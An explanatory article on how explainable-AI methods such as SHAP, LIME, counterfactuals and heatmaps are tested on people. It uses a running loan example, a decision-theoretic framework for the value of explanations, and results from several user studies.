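# Testing interpretability methods on people: which explanations users find useful and understandable

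## Explanation methods and what it means to test them on people

An explanation method produces an account, meant for people, of what a machine-learning model does or why it gave a particular output. The field that builds these methods is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. It dates back to at least the 1980s, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) attributes its growth over the past decade to the spread of AI in places like hospitals and courts. Developers usually promise that their explanations will help the people who read them. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan might learn what to change, or a doctor might notice that a diagnosis was based on a smudge in the scan. The direct way to test whether explanations help is to give them to people and measure what those people can then do.

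A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated risk of default. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. If the function is small, a person can read it like a points table. A neural network passes the input through many layers of multiplication, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. An engineer can print out every number in such a network and still not know why it refused a loan. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a "black box" as a function that is too complicated for people to understand or that a company keeps secret.

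Rudin proposes training readable models instead, by restricting the form the function may take. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Readability comes in degrees. Molnar would call only very short decision trees and very sparse formulas readable as a whole, but people can still inspect individual terms in a formula with hundreds of them.

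The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed for a trained model that people cannot read directly. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be a readable version of the model and could replace the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misidentify what produced them. In the data Rudin worked with, criminal history correlates with race, so an explanation could attribute a prediction to race and mimic the model rather well, although the model never used race. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output.

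Eight years later, Rudin and her co-authors still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but they concede in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable form. Post-hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available.

### One refused loan, explained five ways

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant's risk of default from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.30, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. One applicant, with four late payments in the past year and $18,000 of debt, scores 0.62. The lender would have to give her the principal reasons for refusing her, under U.S. rules quoted in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021).

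A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Her attribution gives late payments +0.20, debts +0.17 and income −0.05. Adding these to the average score of 0.30 gives her score of 0.62.

SHAP, one of the most common attribution methods, uses a calculation from game theory. It starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order, recording how much the prediction changes each time. Say the late payments add 0.10 when her debts are not yet in the calculation and 0.30 when they are, because this model treats the combination as especially bad. Each situation occurs in half of the orders, so the late payments get the average, 0.20. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for inputs similar to the one being explained. For images, the attribution is usually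 a heatmap that colours the regions that mattered most.

The +0.20 is the late payments' share of the score she got, not the amount her score would fall without them. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* warns against reading an attribution as that kind of forecast, which here would predict a score of 0.42. In this invented model, an applicant with her debts and income but an ordinary payment record scores 0.32, because the late payments were adding 0.30 on top of the debts.

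For that she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted the change to be as small as possible. One candidate is "with one late payment instead of four, you would have scored 0.47 and received the loan." Another is "with debts of $9,000 instead of $18,000, you would have scored 0.48." Both can be true of the same model. She cannot undo a late payment, but she may be able to pay down a debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which inputs a person can change.

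An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data, such as "a past borrower with four late payments and $17,000 of debt failed to repay." Some models classify by finding the most similar past cases, and Molnar notes that for these models the similar cases fully explain the prediction. With any other model, the reader has to guess which shared traits affected the prediction.

A rule gives conditions under which the output almost never changes. For this applicant, the rule might be that the lender nearly always refuses people with three or more late payments and debts above $15,000, whatever their income. Researchers call such rules anchors. They are easy to apply but give no information about anyone who doesn't meet the conditions.

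Finally, the lender could write her a one-sentence explanation: "We refused your application mainly because of repeated late payments and high debts; your income counted slightly in your favour." Several recent systems use a language model to turn attribution figures into prose like this, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen of them. If a language model made the lending decision itself, one could also ask it why. Its reply would be a self-explanation, which is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer, and it isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

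### Understandable and useful

An explanation makes a model understandable to someone if that person can afterwards say or predict what the model does. It is useful if the person does some task better with it than without it. In the loan case, an explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. People often treat them as the same property, perhaps because it seems obvious that understanding something helps in dealing with it.

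The applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if her debts had been $9,000 might pay off half of what she owes, apply again and succeed. The explanation would have been useful to her, even though she could not say how the model treats income or what it would do with her neighbour's application. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals to help people "act rather than merely understand".

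Suppose a credit officer at the lender has read hundreds of attributions and can predict the model's score on a new file to within a few points. She understands the model well, but her job is to catch the applicants it refuses who would have repaid. Our applicant's late payments may date from a month in hospital. The attribution shows that late payments raised the score, but not whether they should have, so the officer may catch no more of the model's mistakes than before. Broniatowski makes a related distinction using a car's "check engine" light. One can describe the mechanism behind the light (the car's software detected irregular fuel flow) or what it means for the driver (they should take the car to a mechanic).

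Researchers have to define "useful" and "understandable" before they can measure them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, distinguish the understanding people report in a questionnaire from the understanding they show in a test, and note that the two often disagree. They also treat understanding the explanation itself as a separate matter. A person can understand the lender's sentence and still be misled by it if the sentence is unfaithful.

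Whether an explanation is useful depends on the task. Kenny and colleagues distinguish five purposes, such as improving a model or knowing when to rely on it, and give each its own measure. For advice like the applicant's, they count the benefit to each person who follows the advice, count zero for everyone else, and average over people. If half of the refused applicants act on their counterfactuals and gain $1,000 each, the explanation is worth an average of $500 per applicant. A flawless counterfactual that nobody acts on is worth nothing by this measure. An officer looking for the model's mistakes would need a different measure, and quite possibly a different explanation.

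### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers still sort tests of explanations by who takes part and how close the task is to real work, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) did in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, credit officers would assess actual loan applications, some with the explanation and some without, and researchers would count the bad loans and wrongful refusals. This gives the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful, but it is expensive because experts' time is scarce, and the result applies mainly to that task and those experts.

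Human-grounded tests give ordinary people simplified tasks. Volunteers might read about invented loan applicants and choose the better of two explanations. Or they might do forward simulation, predicting the model's output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. An attribution shown with the final score would reveal the answer, so researchers commonly show explanations for some applicants and ask about others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on models' internal mechanisms, recommends this kind of test on unseen inputs. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one applicant and her score, then predicts the output for a changed application, say with the debts halved. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person instead names the change that would produce a desired output. Both kinds of simulation test whether a model is understandable, but they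 don't show that anyone makes better lending decisions.

Evaluation at the functionally-grounded level involves no people. A computer scores the explanation, for example by how few inputs it mentions or how far blanking out its highest-ranked inputs moves the prediction. This takes little time and money, which probably helps explain why faithfulness scores appear in 56 percent of the recent conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed and user studies in only 11 percent.

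Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the levels to be connected. A calculated score is a reasonable substitute for people only once experiments have shown that explanations with better scores help people more, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers tend to skip this step. The step matters because an attribution over forty inputs may be more faithful than one over three but less useful to an officer with two minutes per file.

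Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a large table with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and a cell for how well people did on that task with that method. Filling one cell takes a whole experiment. But the table helps in reading the evidence, because two studies that rank the same methods differently may have tested them on different tasks.

### What to compare an explanation with

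If people who see an explanation predict a model's output correctly 80 percent of the time, that result alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. Even without an explanation, most people would guess that a lender turns down someone with four late payments. So a test needs comparison groups, and what a difference between them can show depends on which groups are compared.

In a hypothetical study, credit officers judge old applications whose outcomes the researchers already know. Officers with no help get 60 percent right, those who see only the model's output get 70 percent, and those who see the output and an attribution get 72 percent. A study with only the first and third groups would report a gain of 12 points, although 10 of them came from the model's output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan,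 2018) found that most studies compare against a group without explanations, and that some add a group without any AI. Without that second group, researchers cannot tell whether the model helped.

The remaining 2 points may come from the attribution, but not necessarily from its content. People who get something extra to read may slow down or pay more attention. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, tests for this. If officers with a placebo also reach 72 percent, the attribution's figures did not cause the improvement. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2021) gave one group of participants heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would make people more engaged. Those participants became worse at predicting the classifier than people who got no heatmap. Because a placebo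 can do harm, an explanation that beats one may still be no better than no explanation.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a chess experiment in which the apparent benefit of explanations depended on the comparison group. Online workers practised puzzles with a program that recommended moves, then solved test puzzles alone. One group got only recommendations. A placebo group also read lines that told them nothing new, like "This move is the most advantageous", and a third group read informative ones, like "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". On a test score that rewarded fast solutions with few mistakes, the informative group averaged 0.129, the recommendation-only group 0.110 and the placebo group 0.102. Only the difference between the informative and placebo groups was statistically significant. The study would therefore have been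 a clear success for explanations if it had included only the placebo comparison, but would have found no reliable effect with only the recommendation-only comparison. The researchers suspect that the messages annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The placebo group saw the same blurring, so comparing it with the informative group isolates the effect of the messages' content. Comparison with the recommendation-only group better shows whether adding explanations was worthwhile overall, interruptions included.

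Comparing one explanation method with another takes similar care. A sentence that describes an attribution also conveys the attribution's information, so Lukassen and colleagues gave all readers the attribution figures and only some of them the prose. Any difference between the groups then had to come from the prose. For tests on real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a more demanding comparison, with how well people do when another person has written the explanation.

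## What theory says about when an explanation can help

Suppose an experiment finds that an explanation makes credit officers 2 points more accurate. How disappointing that is depends on how many points they could have gained. As Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, a small gain could mean that the explanation failed, that the task was too easy or too hard, or that the participants were aiming for something other than what the researchers scored.

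In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how to calculate the available gain before running an experiment. Their method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

### The best score anyone could get

The researcher starts by specifying four things. The state is the relevant fact that the decision-maker doesn't yet know, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The actions are the available choices, here to approve or refuse. The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. The signal is everything the decision-maker sees before choosing: the application, the model's output and perhaps an explanation. Some mistakes can score lower than others. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores something in between.

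Next comes an imaginary perfect reasoner, who knows how often each signal goes with each state but not the state in the case at hand. On seeing a signal, this reasoner works out how likely each state is and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score is

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

where v is a signal, a an action, s a state and u the utility. Nobody who sees the same signals can do better on average. A perfect reasoner who sees nothing has to take the same action every time, and the score of the best fixed action is written R(∅).

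Ten applicants are enough to show how this works. Their files differ only in their late payments.

| Late payments in the file | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Four, all in one month | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four, spread over the year | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Without the files, the best policy is to approve everyone, which is right for six applicants out of ten, so R(∅) is 0.6. With the files, the perfect reasoner refuses only the five people whose late payments are spread over the year and gets nine decisions right, so R(X), the best score with the input X, is 0.9. The one mistake is unavoidable because one of those five would repay but has the same file as the four who wouldn't.

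Now suppose the lender's model makes the same recommendations, but a credit officer has the final say. She looks only at the number of late payments. When the model recommends approving someone with four, she assumes the model is wrong and refuses, so she gets seven right. Then the lender adds a one-word explanation naming the input that mattered most. It is "timing" for the two applicants whose late payments fell in one month and "number" for everyone else. The word "timing" prompts the officer to check the dates on one of those two files, and she approves that applicant. She doesn't check the other file, so she now gets eight right.

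### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

The perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from that word. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for every explanation computed only from the input and the output. Their Proposition 1 states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's output and Z the explanation. To see why, imagine two perfect reasoners. Ann has the file and the model's recommendation, and Ben has both of these plus the explanation. Ben can ignore the explanation, so he can do at least as well as Ann. But Ann can compute the explanation herself, since it depends only on things she already has, and then do whatever Ben would do. So they get the same score. The paper's formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: processing a signal can never make it more useful, whatever the decision. By the same reasoning, the recommendation itself adds nothing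 for someone who has every input that the model uses.

The perfect reasoner is a demanding ideal, because it already knows how often people with each kind of file repay, which is what the lender trained a model to estimate. The proposition also doesn't apply if the model uses data that the officer can't see, such as bank records, because an explanation could then tell her something about those records.

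When she does have the whole file, though, the explanation cannot add facts about the applicant. It can only help her get more out of the file than she would alone. Hullman calls this "unlocking" information in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people who could benefit. Some, like our officer, take in the file imperfectly and find the explanation easier to process. Others understand the file but choose erratically, and could use the explanation to judge whether the recommendation is likely to be right.

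### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities.

| Value | Formula | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that the input can add to the best fixed action | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(Aᴴ) | The most that the input can add to people's own decisions | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Behavioral | B − B₀ | Real people's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |

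Aᴴ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(Aᴴ) is the score of a perfect reasoner who sees only those decisions. R(Aᴴ) can be higher than the people's own score. If an officer were always wrong, a perfect reasoner could reverse every decision and always be right. In our example both scores are 0.7.

The theoretic value is a property of the task, not of the explanation, and the paper recommends calculating it first. If it is large, researchers should collect some unaided decisions and calculate the human-complementary value. An experiment with explanations is worth running only if that value is large too. Researchers can then compare the experiment's result with what was possible. The one-word explanation, for example, achieved half of the 0.2 that was available.

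However, only the experiment can measure the behavioral value. The theory doesn't determine that the officer would check one file out of two. She might have checked both or neither. She might also have taken the explanations as a sign that the model was thorough and approved everyone it recommended, or lost patience with them and started refusing applicants she used to approve. The behavioral value can be negative even when the other two are large. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the best fixed action. According to the paper, that is a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the overall repayment rate would have helped.

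One can also compare explanation methods by how much an explanation conveys by itself, R(Z) − R(∅), and how much it adds to people's decisions, R(Aᴴ, Z) − R(Aᴴ). The two values can differ greatly. Of the eight applicants marked "number", four would repay and four would default, so a perfect reasoner who saw only the one-word explanations would get six out of ten right, no better than by approving everyone. Combined with the officer's decisions, the same explanations add the full 0.2, because "timing" marks exactly the two people she wrongly refuses. When Guo and colleagues ran these calculations on a chest X-ray task, similar past cases conveyed more by themselves than LIME or SHAP did, but no method added much to the decisions they had derived from radiologists' reports.

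They also use the distinction to dispute the claim in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer.

### Two older experiments and a newer one

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments in which people classified texts with a model's help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their accuracy rose by 0.10 when they saw heatmaps of the influential words, by 0.08 when they saw similar reviews, and by 0.07 when they saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation tested changed their accuracy by more than 0.02.

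The calculated values fit this pattern. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews could, by themselves, supply between 26 and 39 percent of what those decisions lacked. Most people can already tell whether a beer review is favourable, and all but one of the explanations in the sentiment experiment added next to nothing to what their decisions already contained. A small pilot without explanations would have provided the human decisions needed to predict this.

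The framework explains the results for random heatmaps less well. These heatmaps carried no information about which words the model relied on, yet they produced a gain of 0.07 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10), compared with 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) for the real ones, and the intervals overlap. The framework can show that there was room to improve, but not why random highlighting helped so much. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely.

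The ceilings also depend partly on how the researchers chose to group similar reviews. They grouped them because every review is unique, so a perfect reasoner who had memorised the data would otherwise appear to score 100 percent. The researchers also already knew the results of both experiments, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a forecast in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* and registered their experiment in advance. They had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Two of the six facts about each house were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had rescaled values, so that the model could use information that people couldn't. Seeing the model's estimate reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. The reduction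 was 5.88 points when ordinary SHAP figures were added, so SHAP didn't help. Another group saw SHAP figures that highlighted the inputs that gave the model information missing from people's own guesses, and their error fell by 6.94 points.

This fits the theory's prediction that people gain when an explanation directs them to what they have missed. But the extra gain was only about one point, in a task that the researchers had designed so that people would miss something.

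### An audit with a language model as the judge

Explanations can also describe what happens inside a model, and Guo and colleagues tested their framework on one such case. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge saw a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model's training data was toxic. The explanation listed the most important internal features and briefly described each. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many recurring patterns.

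A perfect reasoner would have needed only three features, because at that point the list alone offered almost all the possible gain and further features added nothing. The actual judge's accuracy didn't change with one or two features. It rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five, but remained well below the ceiling.

The judge was Qwen3-14B, a language model that had also written the feature descriptions. The 0.04 gain therefore shows only how much such lists help Qwen, and they might help human auditors more or less. Only the prompts with features described Qwen as a security analyst, which could also have affected the comparison. This probably made little difference, because the one-feature prompt included that description too and produced no gain.

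### What the reader has to know already

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove a result similar to Proposition 1, but for someone who knows nothing about the task instead of everything. They distinguish between understanding what the model's answer is, what the right answer is, and whether the model is wrong. An explanation derived from the model alone can help anyone predict the model's answer. But once people can see that answer, the explanation can help them find the right answer or spot the model's errors only if they know something about the task.

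The proof assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can. If an explanation derived from the model revealed anything more about the truth, the model could have used that information to give a better answer. Someone with no knowledge of the task therefore can never outperform the model and should just follow it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but understands no human language. If a heatmap highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model files texts containing this string under sports, but cannot tell whether the model should. A human can judge whether the model used relevant information and drew a sensible conclusion from it. For example, someone who knows that educated people reoffend less often would distrust a prediction that counted a defendant's education against him.

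An explanation of this kind can therefore improve the decisions only of people between these two extremes, because the perfect reasoner has no more information to extract and the alien has nothing to compare the explanation with. Guo and colleagues agree about the alien, but add that an explanation could still help a completely uninformed person by directly stating something about the right answer, such as the probability that the model is correct.

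But someone who knows a little can do worse than someone who knows nothing. In our example, a person with no knowledge of lending would follow the model every time and get nine applicants right, while the credit officer gets seven.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. The participants saw a model's answer and which of the two inputs it had supposedly relied on. The researchers renamed the inputs "feature A" and "feature B" for some participants, who agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw the real names.

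Seventy participants believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. They agreed with the model 91 percent of the time when the explanation pointed to education and 84 percent when it pointed to age, although the model's answers were the same. So people check explanations against what they believe. The experiment can't show whether this checking makes people more accurate, because the researchers made up the model's answers.

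Checking an explanation against one's beliefs can backfire even when the beliefs are true. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a truck's cargo by subtracting the empty truck's weight from the reading on a scale. The model needs the empty truck's weight even if it is unrelated to the cargo's weight. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists LIME, SHAP and several other methods that give suppressors a non-zero score. A reader who correctly believes that truck weight and cargo are unrelated could see that score and reject a good estimate.

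### What an attribution can fail to convey

Even a well-informed reader may be unable to get the information she needs from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for reasonably flexible models, an attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at revealing how the model behaves near a given input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of simpler models, the model's attribution is the sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

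A model with a single input shows the idea. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt, the average score is 0.30, and an applicant with $18,000 of debt scores 0.62. Completeness requires the attribution for her debt to be +0.32. Two models can have the same average and give her the same score, yet paying off $1,000 would lower her score in one and raise it in the other, where the curve dips at $18,000. The attribution is +0.32 in both, so nobody could tell from it whether paying off $1,000 would help her. With more inputs, linearity lets one repeat the argument for each input separately.

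The theorems describe worst cases. They show that an attribution can fail completely, but not how often real models behave in ways that cause this. If a lender's scores always rise with debt, the applicant can safely conclude that paying some off will help. She could also avoid the problem by having the lender rerun her application with $17,000 of debt. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it directly.

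Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, on rankings of inputs by importance. Income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated in lending data, so a model can rely mainly on either. If a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may be just as good but rely more on the other input. A ranking that stays the same across seeds must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it lists the two inputs as tied.

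Caraker and colleagues found unstable attribution rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. A lender that has to give an applicant the principal reason for a refusal might therefore name her income after one training run and her debt ratio after another, and each reason would be correct for the model it came from. Averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable inputs then tie, so the lender still has no single principal reason to give.

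## Experiments in which people predict what a model will do

Researchers often test whether an explanation has helped people understand a model by asking them to predict the model's output. An explanation that contains everything a person needs may still not help, because she may misread it, forget it or fail to see what follows from it.

### How a prediction test works

Forward simulation usually has two phases. In the training phase, a volunteer might study sixteen loan applicants, each with the model's decision and an explanation of it. In the test phase, she sees new applicants and predicts what the model decided. Her score is the share of predictions that match the model's decisions. Researchers compare it with the scores of people who studied the same applicants without explanations.

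The model's decisions have to stay hidden during the test. Explanations can reveal those decisions, so many researchers remove the explanations too, and people have to rely on what they learned in the training phase. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, counted three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them.

People can also score well by predicting the right answer instead of the model's answer. If a lender's model is right about 85 percent of applicants, a loan officer who could tell exactly who would repay would match the model 85 percent of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was wrong in half of them and its two possible outputs were equally common. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores 50 percent on average, the same as someone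 who guesses.

In counterfactual simulation, volunteers can see the explanation of the original case while they make their prediction. Only the model's decision for the changed case has to stay hidden. Chance accuracy is 50 percent if half of the changes reverse the decision.

Participants who understood the explanations may still score low if they forget them. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. To reduce this problem, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated between training and testing, and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin and colleagues, let participants look back at the training images.

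### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers often try to make explanations more faithful, assuming that people will then understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by making heatmaps less correct in controlled steps while keeping their appearance the same.

Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. The researchers made each curve by generating a random walk of 200 points and adding a bump (Class A) or a dip (Class B) 30 points long at a random place. The random walk had bumps and dips of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked where the researchers had added the bump or dip.

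The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a real AI, so they knew what a fully correct heatmap looked like and could make others wrong by an exact amount. They did this by sliding the highlighted region sideways. In a 70 percent correct heatmap, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points lay on the bump or dip and the other 9 lay beside it.

Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They made 20 predictions with feedback after each, then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted. The heatmaps stayed on screen throughout, but didn't give the answer away because they showed where to look and not whether there was a bump or a dip. The two classes were equally common, so chance accuracy was 0.5. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

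| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

People with the 70 and 55 percent heatmaps did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones, and hardly better than chance. Baer and colleagues treated a drop of 0.10 in prediction accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. Accuracy was only 0.019 lower with the 55 percent heatmaps than with the 70 percent ones, and the data rule out a drop as large as 0.10. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, below which further errors in the heatmaps make little difference.

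The results don't show where the threshold lies, because the comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Average accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. A slightly wrong heatmap may therefore do no harm, or may lead people to get about three more predictions in 20 wrong.

There may also be no threshold. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same four averages. Accuracy fell by about as much between 85 and 70 percent (0.081) as between 100 and 85 percent, and at 70 percent it was within 0.05 of chance, so it had little further to fall.

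Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of their 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. With the 70 and 55 percent heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. So the errors mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model at all.

Of the 23 good predictors who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the pattern the AI used, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Abstract curves are hard to describe, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words. Others may have learned to react to the shape under the highlighting without forming a general idea of the AI's rule. Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, described only the heatmap and not the curve. A correct heatmap shows which part of the input matters, but readers still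 have to work out which feature of that part matters.

Every group had heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether people with the worst heatmaps would have done better with none. The percentages also don't apply to real methods, because the errors in LIME and SHAP explanations aren't sideways shifts of a highlighted region, and the usual faithfulness scores don't measure overlap with a known region.

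### Earlier comparisons of methods

Most earlier experiments compared whole explanation methods instead of varying one property of an explanation. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some students saw LIME attributions or anchors. Others saw prototypes (the most similar case the model had learned) or a series of small edits that led to a different output. The fifth method combined the other four. Students predicted the model's outputs, received explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar two-round design to test self-explanations.

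The students made 2,166 predictions. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points (plus or minus 8.83), from an average of about 71 percent before explanations. On counterfactual questions, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.53 points (plus or minus 8.55), from about 63 percent. Nothing else, including the combination of methods, had a reliable effect. Students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

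Even the two successes are uncertain. The paper's main results include 20 comparisons, and at the usual level of significance, about one in 20 would appear to succeed by chance if no method worked. Colin and colleagues also object that every participant saw the cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gains. But most of the estimates had a margin of error of around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits.

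One test item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its rating of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The anchor for the first sentence was the single word "bittersweet", which the second sentence doesn't contain, so the anchor didn't apply. LIME gave tiny weights to all five of its words, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing three of them would reverse the rating. After seeing the explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on their earlier guesses.

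Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2021, with 1,150 online workers and six methods for producing heatmaps. Each person saw only one method, so practice with one could not affect their results with another. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times in total.

The researchers tried three scenarios. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified. After screening, about 240 people remained in each scenario. The table shows the accuracy of people who trained with each method divided by that of people who trained without heatmaps,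 so 1.00 means no benefit. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Saliency, which colours pixels by how strongly a small change in them would affect the output, tied for last place on the dogs and for first place on the leaves. The leaf results are close, so their order may be partly luck, but the differences between scenarios are too large to dismiss. In the last round with the dogs, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84 percent of outputs correctly, compared with 63 percent for people without heatmaps. No method helped with the foxes.

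Colin and colleagues suspect that the foxes were hard because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a husky classifier's heatmap highlights the snow, most people can guess the rule, but if a fox classifier's heatmap highlights the ears, they still don't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour mattered. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, the researchers tested only three scenarios, which also differed in other ways.

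They also measured each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful methods weren't more useful, and some of the least useful ones were among the most faithful. Baer and colleagues later found that people predict worse when heatmaps are less correct, but they varied correctness over a wide range and kept the heatmaps' appearance constant. The six methods in the earlier study differ in how cluttered their heatmaps look, and their faithfulness may not have differed enough to affect anyone. Together, the studies suggest that large errors in an explanation do harm, but that a slightly higher faithfulness score is a poor reason to expect people to understand more.

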